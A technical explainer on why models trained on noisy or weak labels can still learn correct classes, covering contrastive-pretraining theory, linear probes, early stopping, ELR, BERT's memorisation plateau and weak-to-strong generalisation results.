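Label noise also seems to affect mainly the minor directions of a classifier's weights. *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?* (2025) found that the largest singular values of the weight matrix hardly changed until the labels became very inaccurate, then fell quickly. Those weights were trained on the noisy labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about pretrained features.

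### Why contrastive pretraining might produce this geometry

In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tried to derive the gap between prominent and minor directions from contrastive pretraining, the family of methods that includes SimCLR.

Their proof divides each class into sub-classes, such as apples and oranges within the class "fruit". It then considers every altered copy of every picture. Any two copies $x_i$ and $x_j$ have a link, whose weight $w_{ij}$ is the probability that both come from the same original picture. Xue and colleagues make two assumptions about these weights:

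- Sub-classes are compact. A copy's links to any two members of its own sub-class have nearly equal weights, with a ratio of at most $1+\delta$ for some small $\delta$.
- Sub-classes are distinguishable. A link between two sub-classes has at most $\xi$ times the weight of a link within one, for some small $\xi$.

According to an earlier result, a network that perfectly minimises a certain contrastive objective produces features that are the best compressed version of the rescaled table of link weights. If $\delta$ and $\xi$ are both zero, the table consists of a separate block for each sub-class, with all entries in a block equal. Each block has only one direction, along which all members of the sub-class share the same position and everything else is at zero. With $\bar{K}$ sub-classes, the features have $\bar{K}$ singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Because the members of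 a sub-class share a true label, the correct labels lie entirely along these $\bar{K}$ directions.

The first theorem extends this to small non-zero $\delta$ and $\xi$. There are still $\bar{K}$ prominent singular values, the correct labels still align with their directions, and the sum of the remaining singular values is on the order of $\sqrt{\delta} + \xi$.

Xue and colleagues then analyse ridge regression on these features. They begin with noise that adds a random Gaussian number to each entry of the label vectors, with total variance $\sigma^2$ per example. Measured against the correct labels of the training set, the expected squared error per example is the sum of a squared bias and a variance. The squared bias is at most

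$$
\frac{b^2}{(1+b)^2} + O(\delta+\xi)
$$

and the variance is at most

$$
\frac{\sigma^2 \bar{K}}{n\,(1+b)^2} + O\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2(\sqrt{\delta}+\xi)}{b}\right)
$$

The bias is the part of the correct labels that the classifier fails to fit, and the variance is the noise that it fits. $O(\cdot)$ omits constant factors. With $b = 0.1$, ten sub-classes, 50,000 examples and $\delta = \xi = 0$, the squared bias is 0.008 and the variance is $0.00017\,\sigma^2$. With 512 equally prominent directions, the variance would be about 51 times as large. A larger $b$ increases the bias, but $b$ must stay well above $\sqrt{\delta}+\xi$, or the last term adds noise from the minor directions.

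Taken literally, the assumption of compact sub-classes is very strong. It requires two crops of the same dog photograph to be about as likely to come from the same original as crops of two different photographs of dogs of the same breed. The first probability is obviously much higher. Real features may still have the geometry that the theorem describes, as Wang and Zhang's measurements suggest. But their networks were trained on ImageNet's class labels rather than with a contrastive objective, so the geometry evidently doesn't depend on contrastive pretraining.

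The assumption of distinguishable sub-classes also becomes harder to satisfy as their number grows. In the detailed proof, links between sub-classes can disturb the singular values by at most an amount proportional to $\bar{K}^{5/2}\xi$. The factor $\bar{K}^{5/2}$ is about 316 for ten sub-classes and 100,000 for a hundred. The actual disturbance may be smaller, but Xue and colleagues use this bound to explain why their linear classifiers did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same noise level.

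### How many wrong labels a linear classifier can tolerate

Real label noise replaces one class with another instead of adding Gaussian numbers. For this case, Xue and colleagues prove that the classifier can recover the correct label of every training example if the noise rate $\alpha$ is low enough. Let $c$ be the largest share of a sub-class's errors that goes to any one wrong class. In the ideal case, with perfectly compact and separate sub-classes of equal size, the condition is

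$$
\alpha < \frac{1}{1+c}
$$

Within a sub-class, a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the labels are correct, and the most common wrong class accounts for at most $\alpha c$. The classifier in effect predicts the most common label in each sub-class, so it is correct if $1-\alpha > \alpha c$, which gives the formula. For symmetric noise over ten classes, $c$ is 1/9, so the classifier tolerates up to 90% wrong labels. When all the errors go to a single wrong class, $c$ is 1 and the limit is 50%. In the asymmetric matrix at the start of the report, 25 of every 30 wrong labels on dogs are "cat", so the limit there is about 55%.

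The theorem's limit on the noise rate is also lower when sub-classes differ in size. With symmetric noise over ten classes, it drops from 90% to 82% if the largest sub-class is twice the size of the smallest. This drop may be an artefact of the proof, which compares the number of correct labels in the smallest sub-class with the number of wrong ones in the largest. A vote within each sub-class wouldn't depend on the size of the others.

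Cheng and colleagues came close to these limits in experiments with frozen SimCLR features. On photographs of dogs and cats, accuracy fell only slightly until the noise rate was near 50%, and on CIFAR-10 it held up until nearly 90%. They attribute the final drop to a shortage of examples, because the correct label's lead near the limit is so small that detecting it takes a lot of data. This is a bigger problem on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class.

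Cheng and colleagues also offer a simpler picture of good features. They treat the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. For two equally common classes whose centres are a distance $d$ apart, the best linear classifier has an error rate of

$$
1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The error rate is 16% when the centres are two spreads apart and 2.3% when they are four apart. Xue and colleagues object that nobody has justified the Gaussian assumption, and that the analysis uses no properties of contrastive learning. Both points are fair for this formula, but Cheng and colleagues' theorem about the unchanged boundary doesn't need Gaussian features.

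The formula gives the accuracy of the best boundary, with or without label noise, but it doesn't describe how a probe finds that boundary from limited data. In the Gaussian picture, the data vary most along the line between the two centres. When the centres are four spreads apart, the variance along that line is only five times the variance in any other direction. The classes can therefore be almost perfectly separable even when the gap between singular values is modest, and a probe with many features and few examples could then still fit a lot of noise.

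### Results on CIFAR at high noise

To test whether contrastive pretraining helps in practice, Xue and colleagues pretrained a small image network, ResNet-32, with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs and then fine-tuned all its weights on noisy CIFAR labels. They compared plain fine-tuning with methods designed for noisy labels, and also combined those methods with pretraining. ELR keeps a model's predictions close to its own earlier ones, Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples, and Crust selects examples that are likely to have correct labels. The accuracies are averages over three runs:

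| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELR | 90.6 | 87.7 | 69.5 | 86.6 | 23.4 |
| Mixup | 89.7 | 84.5 | 40.7 | 86.3 | 15.1 |
| Crust | 85.3 | 86.8 | 33.8 | 76.7 | 18.5 |
| Pretraining, plain fine-tuning | 88.8 | 82.8 | 72.0 | 83.5 | 36.7 |
| Pretraining with ELR | 91.3 | 89.1 | 77.7 | 89.7 | 35.9 |
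| Pretraining with Mixup | 90.8 | 84.6 | 74.8 | 87.5 | 30.3 |
| Pretraining with Crust | 86.5 | 87.6 | 77.9 | 85.9 | 34.8 |

At 80% label noise on CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning after pretraining scored 72.0%, against 69.5% for ELR, the best of the eleven methods without pretraining. The ELR result had a standard deviation of 5 points, so this lead may be due to chance. The lead is much clearer on CIFAR-100, at 36.7% to 23.4%.

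At lower noise rates on CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning after pretraining did worse than ELR without pretraining. Pretraining still improved all three specialised methods at these rates, but usually by only a point or two. At 80% noise, it added 8 points to ELR, 34 to Mixup and 44 to Crust. The comparison doesn't include plain training from scratch, so it doesn't show how much pretraining helps without a specialised method.

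A ResNet-34 with about 46 times as many parameters, pretrained in the same way and fine-tuned with Mixup, did much better, reaching 90.8% on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise and 69.4% on CIFAR-100. Xue and colleagues expected this, because larger networks can minimise the contrastive objective further, which brings their features closer to those in the theorem. But the larger network may also simply be a better classifier, and there is no ResNet-34 trained without pretraining to compare it with.

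These experiments don't test the theorems directly, because the theorems cover a linear classifier on frozen features, and fine-tuning all the weights changes the features too. Xue and colleagues argue that a similar gap in singular values slows overfitting early in fine-tuning. Wang and Zhang tried one fine-tuned network, on CIFAR-100 at 20% noise, and found that keeping most or all of the directions worked best. Fine-tuning had updated some of its layers on the noisy labels. But removing directions didn't help with frozen features on that dataset at that noise rate either, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the theorems extend to fine-tuned networks.

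### Errors and tasks that the proofs leave out

Ridge regression fits 91% of the labels' component along a direction with $v = 1$, whether that component reflects correct labels or errors. The proofs assume that errors are spread thinly over many directions. If errors follow a prominent direction, the same geometry that protects against random noise makes the classifier learn them.

Suppose a dataset has ten classes with ten equally large sub-classes each, and someone has labelled every husky "wolf". Only 1% of the labels are wrong, far below the 50% limit. But huskies have a prominent direction in the model's features, and all the labels along it are wrong, so the classifier learns that huskies are wolves. Xue and colleagues define $\alpha$ as the noise rate of the whole training set, but their proof requires that no sub-class has a higher rate. The rule that gave Hausa news the topic "Africa"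 whenever a text named an African country could cause the same problem if such texts form a distinct group in the model's features. A weak supervisor could also cause it if it makes the same mistake on every input of a certain kind.

Cheng and colleagues tested frozen SimCLR features with feature-dependent noise on CIFAR-10. At a noise rate of 60%, a linear probe reached 25.7% accuracy, while a network trained from scratch on the same labels reached 44.6%. They suspected that the errors had made some labels much more common than others, so they discarded examples with common labels until every label was equally frequent. The probe's accuracy rose to 82.1%.

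For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, and 40% of the dogs and 10% of the cats are mislabelled, giving 700 "dog" labels and 1,300 "cat" labels. Discarding 600 of the "cat" examples at random balances the labels and leaves 26% of the remaining dogs and 17% of the remaining cats mislabelled. These error rates are much closer to the equality that Cheng and colleagues' theorem requires. Balancing the labels works if the main problem is that error rates differ between classes. It wouldn't correct the huskies, because every husky left in the dataset would still be labelled "wolf".

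The proofs also assume that the prominent directions are the ones that matter for the task. If the correct labels in the ridge example lay along a minor direction instead, ridge regression would fit 1% of the correct labels and 1% of the noise in the other minor directions, so the penalty would no longer favour the correct labels. Weakening the penalty would increase both fractions equally. A model pretrained on ordinary photographs could have this problem with medical images if its prominent directions reflect colour or lighting and its features vary only slightly with signs of disease.

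Medical images seem harder. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, trained linear probes on frozen DINOv2 features to sort 25,331 close-up photographs of skin into eight diagnoses. Accuracy, averaged equally over the diagnoses, fell from 62.2% with the original labels to 40.9% with 40% symmetric noise. By the formula for ideal features, eight classes should tolerate up to 87.5% symmetric noise. Asymmetric noise at the same 40% rate reduced accuracy less, to 48.1%, although the formula's maximum tolerable rate is lower for asymmetric noise.

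Li and Wang didn't measure the singular values, so these results can't show whether the signs of disease lie along minor directions. The dataset also has 12,875 pictures of the most common diagnosis but only 239 of the rarest. If symmetric noise mislabels 40% of the common pictures, about 740 of them are labeled with the rarest diagnosis, while only about 140 pictures that really show it keep the correct label. If the features were well separated, the mislabeled common pictures would still be outnumbered by the correctly labeled ones around them. But when features overlap as much as these seem to, wrong labels can easily outnumber the correct ones among pictures that resemble a rare diagnosis.

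## Why networks fit correct labels first, and how pretraining prolongs that stage

The ridge formula describes a classifier at the end of training, with a penalty on large weights. But the pretrained networks in Jiang and colleagues' experiments were most accurate well before the end of training, which suggests that they fitted most of the correct labels before most of the wrong ones. A gap between prominent and minor directions can produce this order even without a penalty.

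### Fitting speed along each direction

Suppose a linear probe starts with all its weights at zero and learns by gradient descent on half the squared error. With feature matrix $F$, noisy labels $\hat{y}$, weights $w$ and step size $h$, each step is

$$
w_{t+1} = w_t + h\,F^\top(\hat{y} - F w_t)
$$

The residual $r_t = \hat{y} - F w_t$ is the part of the labels that the probe hasn't fitted yet. Substituting the step into this definition gives

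$$
r_{t+1} = (I - h\,FF^\top)\,r_t
$$

Along a direction with squared singular value $v$, multiplying by $FF^\top$ is the same as multiplying by $v$. Each step therefore multiplies the residual along that direction by $1-hv$, and after $t$ steps the probe has fitted the fraction

$$
1-(1-hv)^t
$$

After 50 steps with $h = 0.1$, the probe fits 99.5% of the labels' component along a direction with $v = 1$, 39% along one with $v = 0.1$, and 0.5% along one with $v = 0.001$. Stopping after $t$ steps acts roughly like a ridge penalty of $b = 1/(ht)$, which is 0.2 here. Ridge regression with that penalty also fits 0.5% along the direction with $v = 0.001$.

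In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs with 20% of the labels flipped, the correct labels lay along one prominent direction with $v = 1$, and the rest of the noisy labels lay along 999 minor ones. The prediction for a dog labelled "cat" now depends on how long the probe trains (positive means "dog"):

| Steps | Minor directions have $v = 0.001$ | Minor directions have $v = 0.01$ | All directions have $v = 1$ |
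|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.245 | +0.238 | −0.410 |
| 50 | +0.589 | +0.519 | −0.995 |
| 500 | +0.522 | −0.030 | −1.000 |
| 5,000 | −0.030 | −0.989 | −1.000 |

The probe starts classifying the dog as a cat after about 470 steps when $v$ is 0.01 in the minor directions, and after about 4,700 steps when $v$ is 0.001. Making $v$ ten times smaller in those directions therefore means the probe takes ten times as long to memorise the wrong label, even though the prominent direction hasn't changed. This only delays memorisation, because the probe eventually fits every label.

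The formula contains nothing about which labels are correct, so the probe fits errors just as quickly if they lie along a prominent direction.

### Early learning in networks without pretraining

Researchers noticed this order in ordinary networks before they connected it with pretraining. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 to compare how small networks learn real data and noise. The networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples first and memorised afterwards. Some regularisation methods also slowed memorisation without much harm to learning on real data. This is more hopeful than Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks fitted random labels even with regularisation switched on, but the two results are compatible because a method can delay memorisation without preventing it.

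The 2017 experiments didn't explain why networks fit correct labels first, but a partial explanation already existed for deep linear networks, which stack several layers with no nonlinearity between them. As *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) recounts, these networks first learn the largest singular values of the correlation between inputs and outputs, so they memorise noise late.

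*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a similar result for nonlinear networks with far more weights than examples, under assumptions about how the data cluster. In the first few steps, while the weights are still near their starting values, the network fits the correct labels and essentially ignores the wrong ones. Fitting the wrong labels takes many more steps because the weights must move much further. In the linear probe, the distance the weights must move likewise depends on what they fit. It is proportional to $1/\sqrt{v}$ for a component of a given size along a direction with squared singular value $v$. Fitting noise along a direction with $v = 0.001$ therefore takes about 32 times as much movement as fitting an equally large component along one with $v = 1$.

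Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that a linear classifier goes through the same two stages as a deep network. The proof assumes that the data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, and that there are slightly fewer features than examples. At a noise rate of 20%, the number of features must be between 80% and 100% of the number of examples. If the clouds are compact enough, the classifier gets better for a while at predicting the true labels of the mislabelled examples, and then memorises every wrong label.

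Their proof uses cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, and measures how strongly each example pulls on the weights. That strength is the difference between the probability the model gives a class and the label's value for that class, which is 1 if the example is labelled as that class and 0 otherwise. If 20 of 100 dog photographs are labelled "cat", and the model starts by giving each photograph a 50% chance of showing a dog, then every photograph pulls with strength 0.5. Eighty pull towards "dog" and 20 towards "cat", so the model learns that these animals are dogs.

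Once the model gives every dog photograph an 80% chance of being a dog, the 80 correct labels each pull the prediction one way with strength 0.2, and the 20 wrong labels each pull it the other way with strength 0.8. Both totals are 16, so the pulls cancel along the features that all dogs share. The model can now improve its fit only through features that differ between photographs, where each wrong label pulls four times as hard as a correct one. With enough of these features, the model can fit the wrong labels one at a time.

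### Using the early predictions against memorisation

Liu and colleagues turned this analysis into the training method ELR, short for early-learning regularisation, which Xue and colleagues later combined with contrastive pretraining. For each training example $i$, ELR keeps a target $t_i$, a vector of class probabilities that it calculates from the model's own past predictions. It then adds a term to the cross-entropy loss:

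$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1-\langle p_i, t_i\rangle\bigr)
$$

Here $p_i$ contains the model's current probabilities, and $\langle p_i, t_i\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The added term becomes more negative as the current and past predictions agree more confidently, so lowering the loss pushes the model toward its earlier predictions. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

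If a dog is labelled "cat" and both the current prediction and the target give "dog" a probability of 0.8, the wrong label alone contributes +0.8 to the gradient for the "dog" score. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this lowers the score. With $\lambda = 3$, the added term contributes −0.9, which brings the total to −0.1, so the wrong label no longer lowers the "dog" score. For a correctly labelled dog with the same prediction and target, the two contributions are −0.2 and −0.9, so the example keeps raising the "dog" score when it would otherwise have little effect.

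Liu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A ResNet-34 trained from scratch without the added term at first predicted the true class of many mislabelled images, then memorised their wrong labels. With the term, it kept predicting the true classes and continued to improve on the correctly labelled images.

ELR relies on good early predictions. Xue and colleagues argue that with extreme noise, a network trained from scratch starts memorising so soon that it never produces reliable targets. Pretraining would then help by lengthening the early stage. This fits their results on CIFAR-10, where pretraining helped ELR much more at 80% noise than at lower rates.

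### What contrastive pretraining changes in full fine-tuning

The formula for fitting speed assumes fixed features, but full fine-tuning changes the features at every step. While the weights are still close to their starting values, however, a network behaves almost like a linear model. The Jacobian then takes the place of the feature matrix. It is a table of how much each output for each picture changes when each weight changes slightly. The network can quickly fit labels that lie along the Jacobian's prominent directions, because small weight changes have a large effect there.

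Xue and colleagues compared the Jacobians of two ResNet-32 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images before training on labels began. One network had random weights and the other had been pretrained with SimCLR. They then trained both on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels randomly flipped and followed the first 50 epochs.

Pretraining hardly improved the alignment between the prominent directions and the correct labels, though the theorem about frozen features might suggest that it would. The part of the correct labels that lay along the ten most prominent directions had a length of 10.014 in the random network, 10.036 after 100 epochs of pretraining and 10.063 after 1,000 epochs. The full label vector has a length of about 31.6, so that part's share of the squared length rose from 10.0% to 10.1%. A measure that covers all the directions and gives the larger ones more weight rose by 4%.

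The ten-direction measurement may be too crude to detect an improvement, though. Predicting a probability of 0.1 for every class on every picture would also account for 10% of the squared length of the labels, even though that prediction doesn't distinguish dogs from cats. The ten most prominent directions may therefore contain little more than the average label in both networks, with the differences between classes in less prominent directions.

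The minor singular values, however, were much smaller after pretraining. As the formula predicts, the pretrained network took much longer to fit the wrong labels. In the random network, the loss on mislabelled images dropped sharply within the first few epochs. The pretrained network reached high test accuracy early on, despite the 80% noise, but pretraining only slowed the fitting of wrong labels. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning all the layers usually reached higher accuracy than training the last layer alone, but it overfitted if it went on for long, especially at high noise rates.

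This result only partly supports the idea that a strong model outperforms its supervisor because the right concept is already prominent. If that were the explanation, pretraining should have made the correct labels easier to fit, but in this experiment it mainly made the wrong ones harder to fit. Shrinking the minor directions does make the concept relatively more prominent, and the ratio between prominent and minor directions determines how long the early stage lasts compared with the time needed to learn the concept. But a network that responds weakly to the peculiarities of single images would resist random errors on many tasks, including ones for which pretraining hadn't made the right concept any more prominent. The evidence also comes from one small network, one dataset and one noise rate, and the Jacobian at the start of training describes the network less accurately as its weights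 change.

### The plateau in pretrained language models

Pretrained language models can go through a long stage in which they have learned the task but barely begun to memorise. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, to find the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. They randomly shuffled up to 50% of the training labels and measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms.

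BERT's training on noisy labels can be divided into three phases. In the first, its scores on the training and validation data rise quickly. In the second, called settling, both scores stay almost level for several epochs. During this phase, BERT matches the wrong labels on mislabelled words less often than random guessing would, because it predicts the words' true classes. In the third phase, it memorises the wrong labels, so its training score rises and its validation score falls. The settling phase gets shorter as the noise rate rises.

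With 30% noise, BERT's validation score during the plateau was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. Because performance stays level for so long, it matters little exactly when training stops. The plateau also makes wrong labels easy to find. Tänzer and colleagues split the training examples into two groups by loss, and this simple detector reached an F1 score above 90% in all their experiments.

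A BERT model with random initial weights scored lower overall and had no plateau, so in this case the plateau comes from pretraining. Two later pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, showed the same three phases. RoBERTa resisted noise best, even though DeBERTa does better on standard benchmarks, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more robust.

Pretraining doesn't always produce a plateau. When Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet on CIFAR-10, it began to memorise noisy labels immediately. This is consistent with Xue and colleagues' results, in which a pretrained ResNet also memorised, but more slowly than a randomly initialised one. Practitioners therefore can't assume that a pretrained model will train for several epochs before it starts memorising. Tänzer and colleagues also didn't measure BERT's singular values, so it is an open question whether small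 minor directions cause its plateau.

Pretrained BERT also forgot less during training. On the news data, it learned to classify some examples correctly and then misclassified about 3% of them at some point, compared with 10% for BERT without pretraining and 78% for a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of language network. The benefit of pretraining was proportionally smaller on a set of biomedical texts, where BERT forgot 17% with pretraining and 26% without.

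The same tendency to favour common patterns makes BERT bad at learning rare classes. A few correct labels for a rare class look much like a few errors, so a method that ignores the errors is likely to ignore the rare class too. Tänzer and colleagues tested how BERT learns rare classes by removing most of the sentences that contained a particular class, such as places. On the news data, BERT needed at least 25 examples of the class before it began to predict it, and about 100 before its performance levelled off. On the biomedical texts, it needed almost 50 examples to begin predicting the class.

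But slow fitting can't fully explain this. BERT's score on the rare class in the training data stayed about the same as the number of examples fell, and it tended to learn the examples in earlier epochs when there were fewer of them. It could fit these examples, but what it learned didn't carry over to new text. Tänzer and colleagues got better results on rare classes by adding a layer that compares each word with the average representation of each class.

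### What remains of the right answer after memorisation

Memorising a wrong label doesn't necessarily erase the right answer from a network. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on problems with known rules. In one task, the model added two four-digit numbers, and 5% of the 40,000 training sums were wrong in every digit. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

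After 4,000 training steps, the model got the first digit of the answer right on almost all the problems with wrong labels, although it had never seen their correct answers. Du and colleagues score only the first digit because the model can usually complete the sum once it has that. The model began to memorise the wrong answers after about 5,000 steps, and by the end of training it gave those answers on the mislabelled problems but still added correctly on new ones.

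Du and colleagues then examined the memorised problems with the logit lens, a technique that applies the network's output layer to the activations of earlier layers. At the third of the four layers, this gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. At the last layer, the correct digit almost never appeared and the memorised one nearly always did. The model was apparently still computing the correct answer, then replacing it with the memorised one.

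In a second task, a model answered questions such as who Adam's mentor has a crush on. To answer correctly, it must first work out who the mentor is, but it could repeat a memorised wrong answer without that step. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the model's activations, it also became worse at giving the memorised answers, so memorisation had built on the reasoning and partly depended on it.

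These models had no pretraining, so early learning doesn't require it. But the conditions were favourable, since only 2% to 10% of the labels were wrong and one exact rule explained all the others. Du and colleagues also point out that the order can be reversed, as in grokking, where a network memorises its training data first and learns the general rule much later.

Where memorisation happens also varies. In the addition model, the wrong answer emerged mainly in the last layer, but Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, found memorisation spread across the layers of pretrained language models. They fine-tuned four 12-layer models on 12 text-classification tasks with 15% of the labels wrong. Replacing any single layer with one that hadn't memorised the errors usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In two tasks examined closely, undoing it completely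 required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. The deeper layers mattered more on tasks where the model generalised well. Resetting or freezing the last layer or two is therefore unlikely to remove the memorised errors from a fine-tuned language model.

### Early stopping with a weak supervisor

If students outperform weak supervisors because they learn the right concept before they learn the supervisor's errors, their accuracy should rise and then fall. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments on reward modelling, this often happened when the student was much larger than its supervisor, and accuracy began to drop well before the end of the first epoch. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

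A drop within the first epoch can't be memorisation in the usual sense, because the student has seen each example at most once and gains nothing by remembering its label. To match the supervisor better on examples it hasn't seen, the student must learn a general pattern in the supervisor's mistakes, and random errors have no such pattern.

The OpenAI team measured how much accuracy students lost by training for too long by picking the step at which each student was most accurate on the true labels. This raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, compared with the end of training. For a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 80%, those gains amount to 3 points and 1 point of accuracy. The effect is modest, and on reward modelling, where the PGR was usually about 10%, even perfect stopping would leave most of the gap unrecovered.

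Using the true labels to decide when to stop training isn't possible in practice, as the team acknowledges, because those labels are assumed to be unavailable. The weak labels can be used instead, but on the language tasks this gave a PGR about 10 points lower.

If the noise is symmetric, noisy validation labels can still show when to stop training. Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, including 40% of those set aside for validation. A model with a true accuracy of 70% will match about 43% of the validation labels, and one with a true accuracy of 80% will match about 49%. Both scores are too low, but the more accurate model still scores higher.

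Validation labels from a weak supervisor can make a worse model score higher than a better one. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student that copies it perfectly agrees with 100% of these labels, while a student that is always right agrees with only 60%. The validation labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, so a student appears to improve as it learns those mistakes.

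Changing the training objective may reduce the need to stop at the right moment. The OpenAI team's confidence term, which gives weight to the student's own predictions when they conflict with the labels, greatly reduced overfitting on the language tasks. For large gaps between supervisor and student, the advantage of using true labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop fell from about 15 points of PGR to about 5. ELR also gives weight to the model's own predictions, but it uses past predictions, while the confidence term uses current ones.

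### A student that beats its teacher without pretraining

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) showed that early stopping can be enough for a student to beat its teacher, even when neither model has been pretrained. Both models are two-layer random feature networks. The neurons in the first layer have fixed random weights, and training adjusts only how the second layer combines their outputs. The student is stronger only because it has many more neurons.

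The teacher learns from unlimited correct data, so all its errors come from having too few neurons. The student starts from zero and learns from unlimited examples labelled by the teacher. It fits each component of the teacher's output at its own speed. After training for a time $t$, it has fitted the fraction

$$
1-e^{-\lambda t}
$$

of a component, where $\lambda$ is large for simple functions of the input and small for complicated ones. This is the probe's formula $1-(1-hv)^t$ in the limit of very small steps.

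The teacher has too few neurons to reproduce the target exactly, and its best approximation includes some unwanted complicated functions. When the target is scaled to have a squared size of 1, the teacher has some squared error $\varepsilon$. Because the teacher is the best possible fit, its output is $1-\varepsilon$ times the target, plus unwanted functions with a squared size of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. Those functions account for $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ of the error, and the missing part of the target accounts for the remaining $\varepsilon^2$. If the target is simple and the student stops training at the right time, it copies nearly all of the teacher's target component and almost none of the unwanted functions, so its error is close to $\varepsilon^2$. With a teacher error of 0.1, the student's could be about 0.01.

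The student can't do better than that, because the teacher's labels contain only $1-\varepsilon$ times the target and nothing in the student's training scales them up. Medvedev and colleagues proved that the squared teacher error is a lower limit for the student. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) showed that a student can reach this limit, up to a constant factor, if the target has a single level of complexity and the teacher has enough neurons to learn it. Their result depends on an approximation that they support with simulations but do not fully prove. They also analyzed other stopping times. A student that never stops training eventually reproduces the teacher, including its errors.

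The right stopping time in the theorem depends on the teacher's error and on how complex the target is. Someone who knew both could decide when to stop without any true labels, but people supervising a model on a task they can't judge are unlikely to know either.

A single stopping time may not suit a target that mixes simple and complicated parts. If the inputs have 100 dimensions, the student takes on the order of 100 times as long to learn a quadratic part as a linear one. Oliveira and Paquette give examples in which the student still beats the teacher, but by less than the best possible margin. BERT's difficulty with rare classes is similar in that a learner that succeeds by favouring some patterns does worse when the right answer includes patterns it neglects.

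Pretraining isn't necessary in these networks because the target is already among the first things the student would learn. Yao and colleagues studied targets that the student wouldn't learn so early. Each depends on a single direction in the input but has no overall linear or quadratic trend along it. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of input dimensions, a student that starts in a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, so it can't beat a supervisor that is better than chance.

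In this model, pretraining finds the direction along which the inputs vary most and starts the student there. If that direction is close enough to the right one, training on weak labels moves the student closer still. The proof guarantees this only for starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, depending on the network's activation function, but in simulations a start about 50 degrees away could be close enough. Students with a good start soon had a lower error than their supervisor. With further training, their error slowly rose back towards the supervisor's level, so training had to stop early even for students that needed pretraining to succeed.

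## How limiting what fine-tuning can change affects robustness

Fine-tuning a pretrained model on noisy labels usually starts from good features and limits how far training can change them. Either the features or the limit could explain why wrong labels do less harm.

Some methods restrict fine-tuning less than a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged, but more than full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Prompt tuning keeps the network's weights fixed but trains a few extra vectors that the network processes along with each input, so the features can shift a little. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small trainable change to some of the weight matrices.

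### Features and limits in a linear probe

Training a similarly limited classifier without pretrained features is one way to separate the two explanations. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on the raw pixels of CIFAR images, with more and more of the labels flipped. It was inaccurate at every noise rate, but it lost little accuracy as the noise increased. A ResNet-50 with all its layers trained on the same labels got much worse. Linear probes on pretrained features were far more accurate than the pixel classifier and lost about as little accuracy as the noise increased. In this experiment, the robustness came mostly from the simple classifier and the accuracy from the features.

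The probes also did well when the labeling errors were made by people. On the noisiest set of Wei and colleagues' crowd labels for CIFAR-10, about 40% of which are wrong, a probe on DINOv2 features reached 95.7% accuracy. To find out why, the researchers compared this probe with one trained on correct labels. They estimated that the most likely label was wrong for at most 4% of the images. For the rest, the errors were spread thinly enough that the correct label was still the most likely one.

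Probes aren't always this steady. Wang and Zhang's probes did much worse, but they were trained on only 5,000 images with a default penalty, whereas Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues used the full CIFAR training sets and chose the penalty by cross-validation on the noisy labels. Even a large training set may not be enough at extreme noise rates. In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels* (2023), Ahn, Ko and colleagues trained probes on CIFAR-100 with 90% symmetric noise. The probe on a pretrained vision transformer peaked at 64.6% accuracy and ended at 39.5%.

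### Prompts and other small changes

CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts that contain the class names. Prompt tuning trains the text around each name but leaves the name fixed. In *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) attribute the method's robustness both to the fixed class names, which reduce the gradients from mislabelled examples, and to the pretrained features, which already contain a lot of knowledge about the classes. A new phrase around "dog" can change which pictures match the word, but it can't easily make an exception for one mislabelled photograph. Wu and colleagues also made CLIP significantly more accurate by tuning its prompt on its own predictions, including the mistaken ones.

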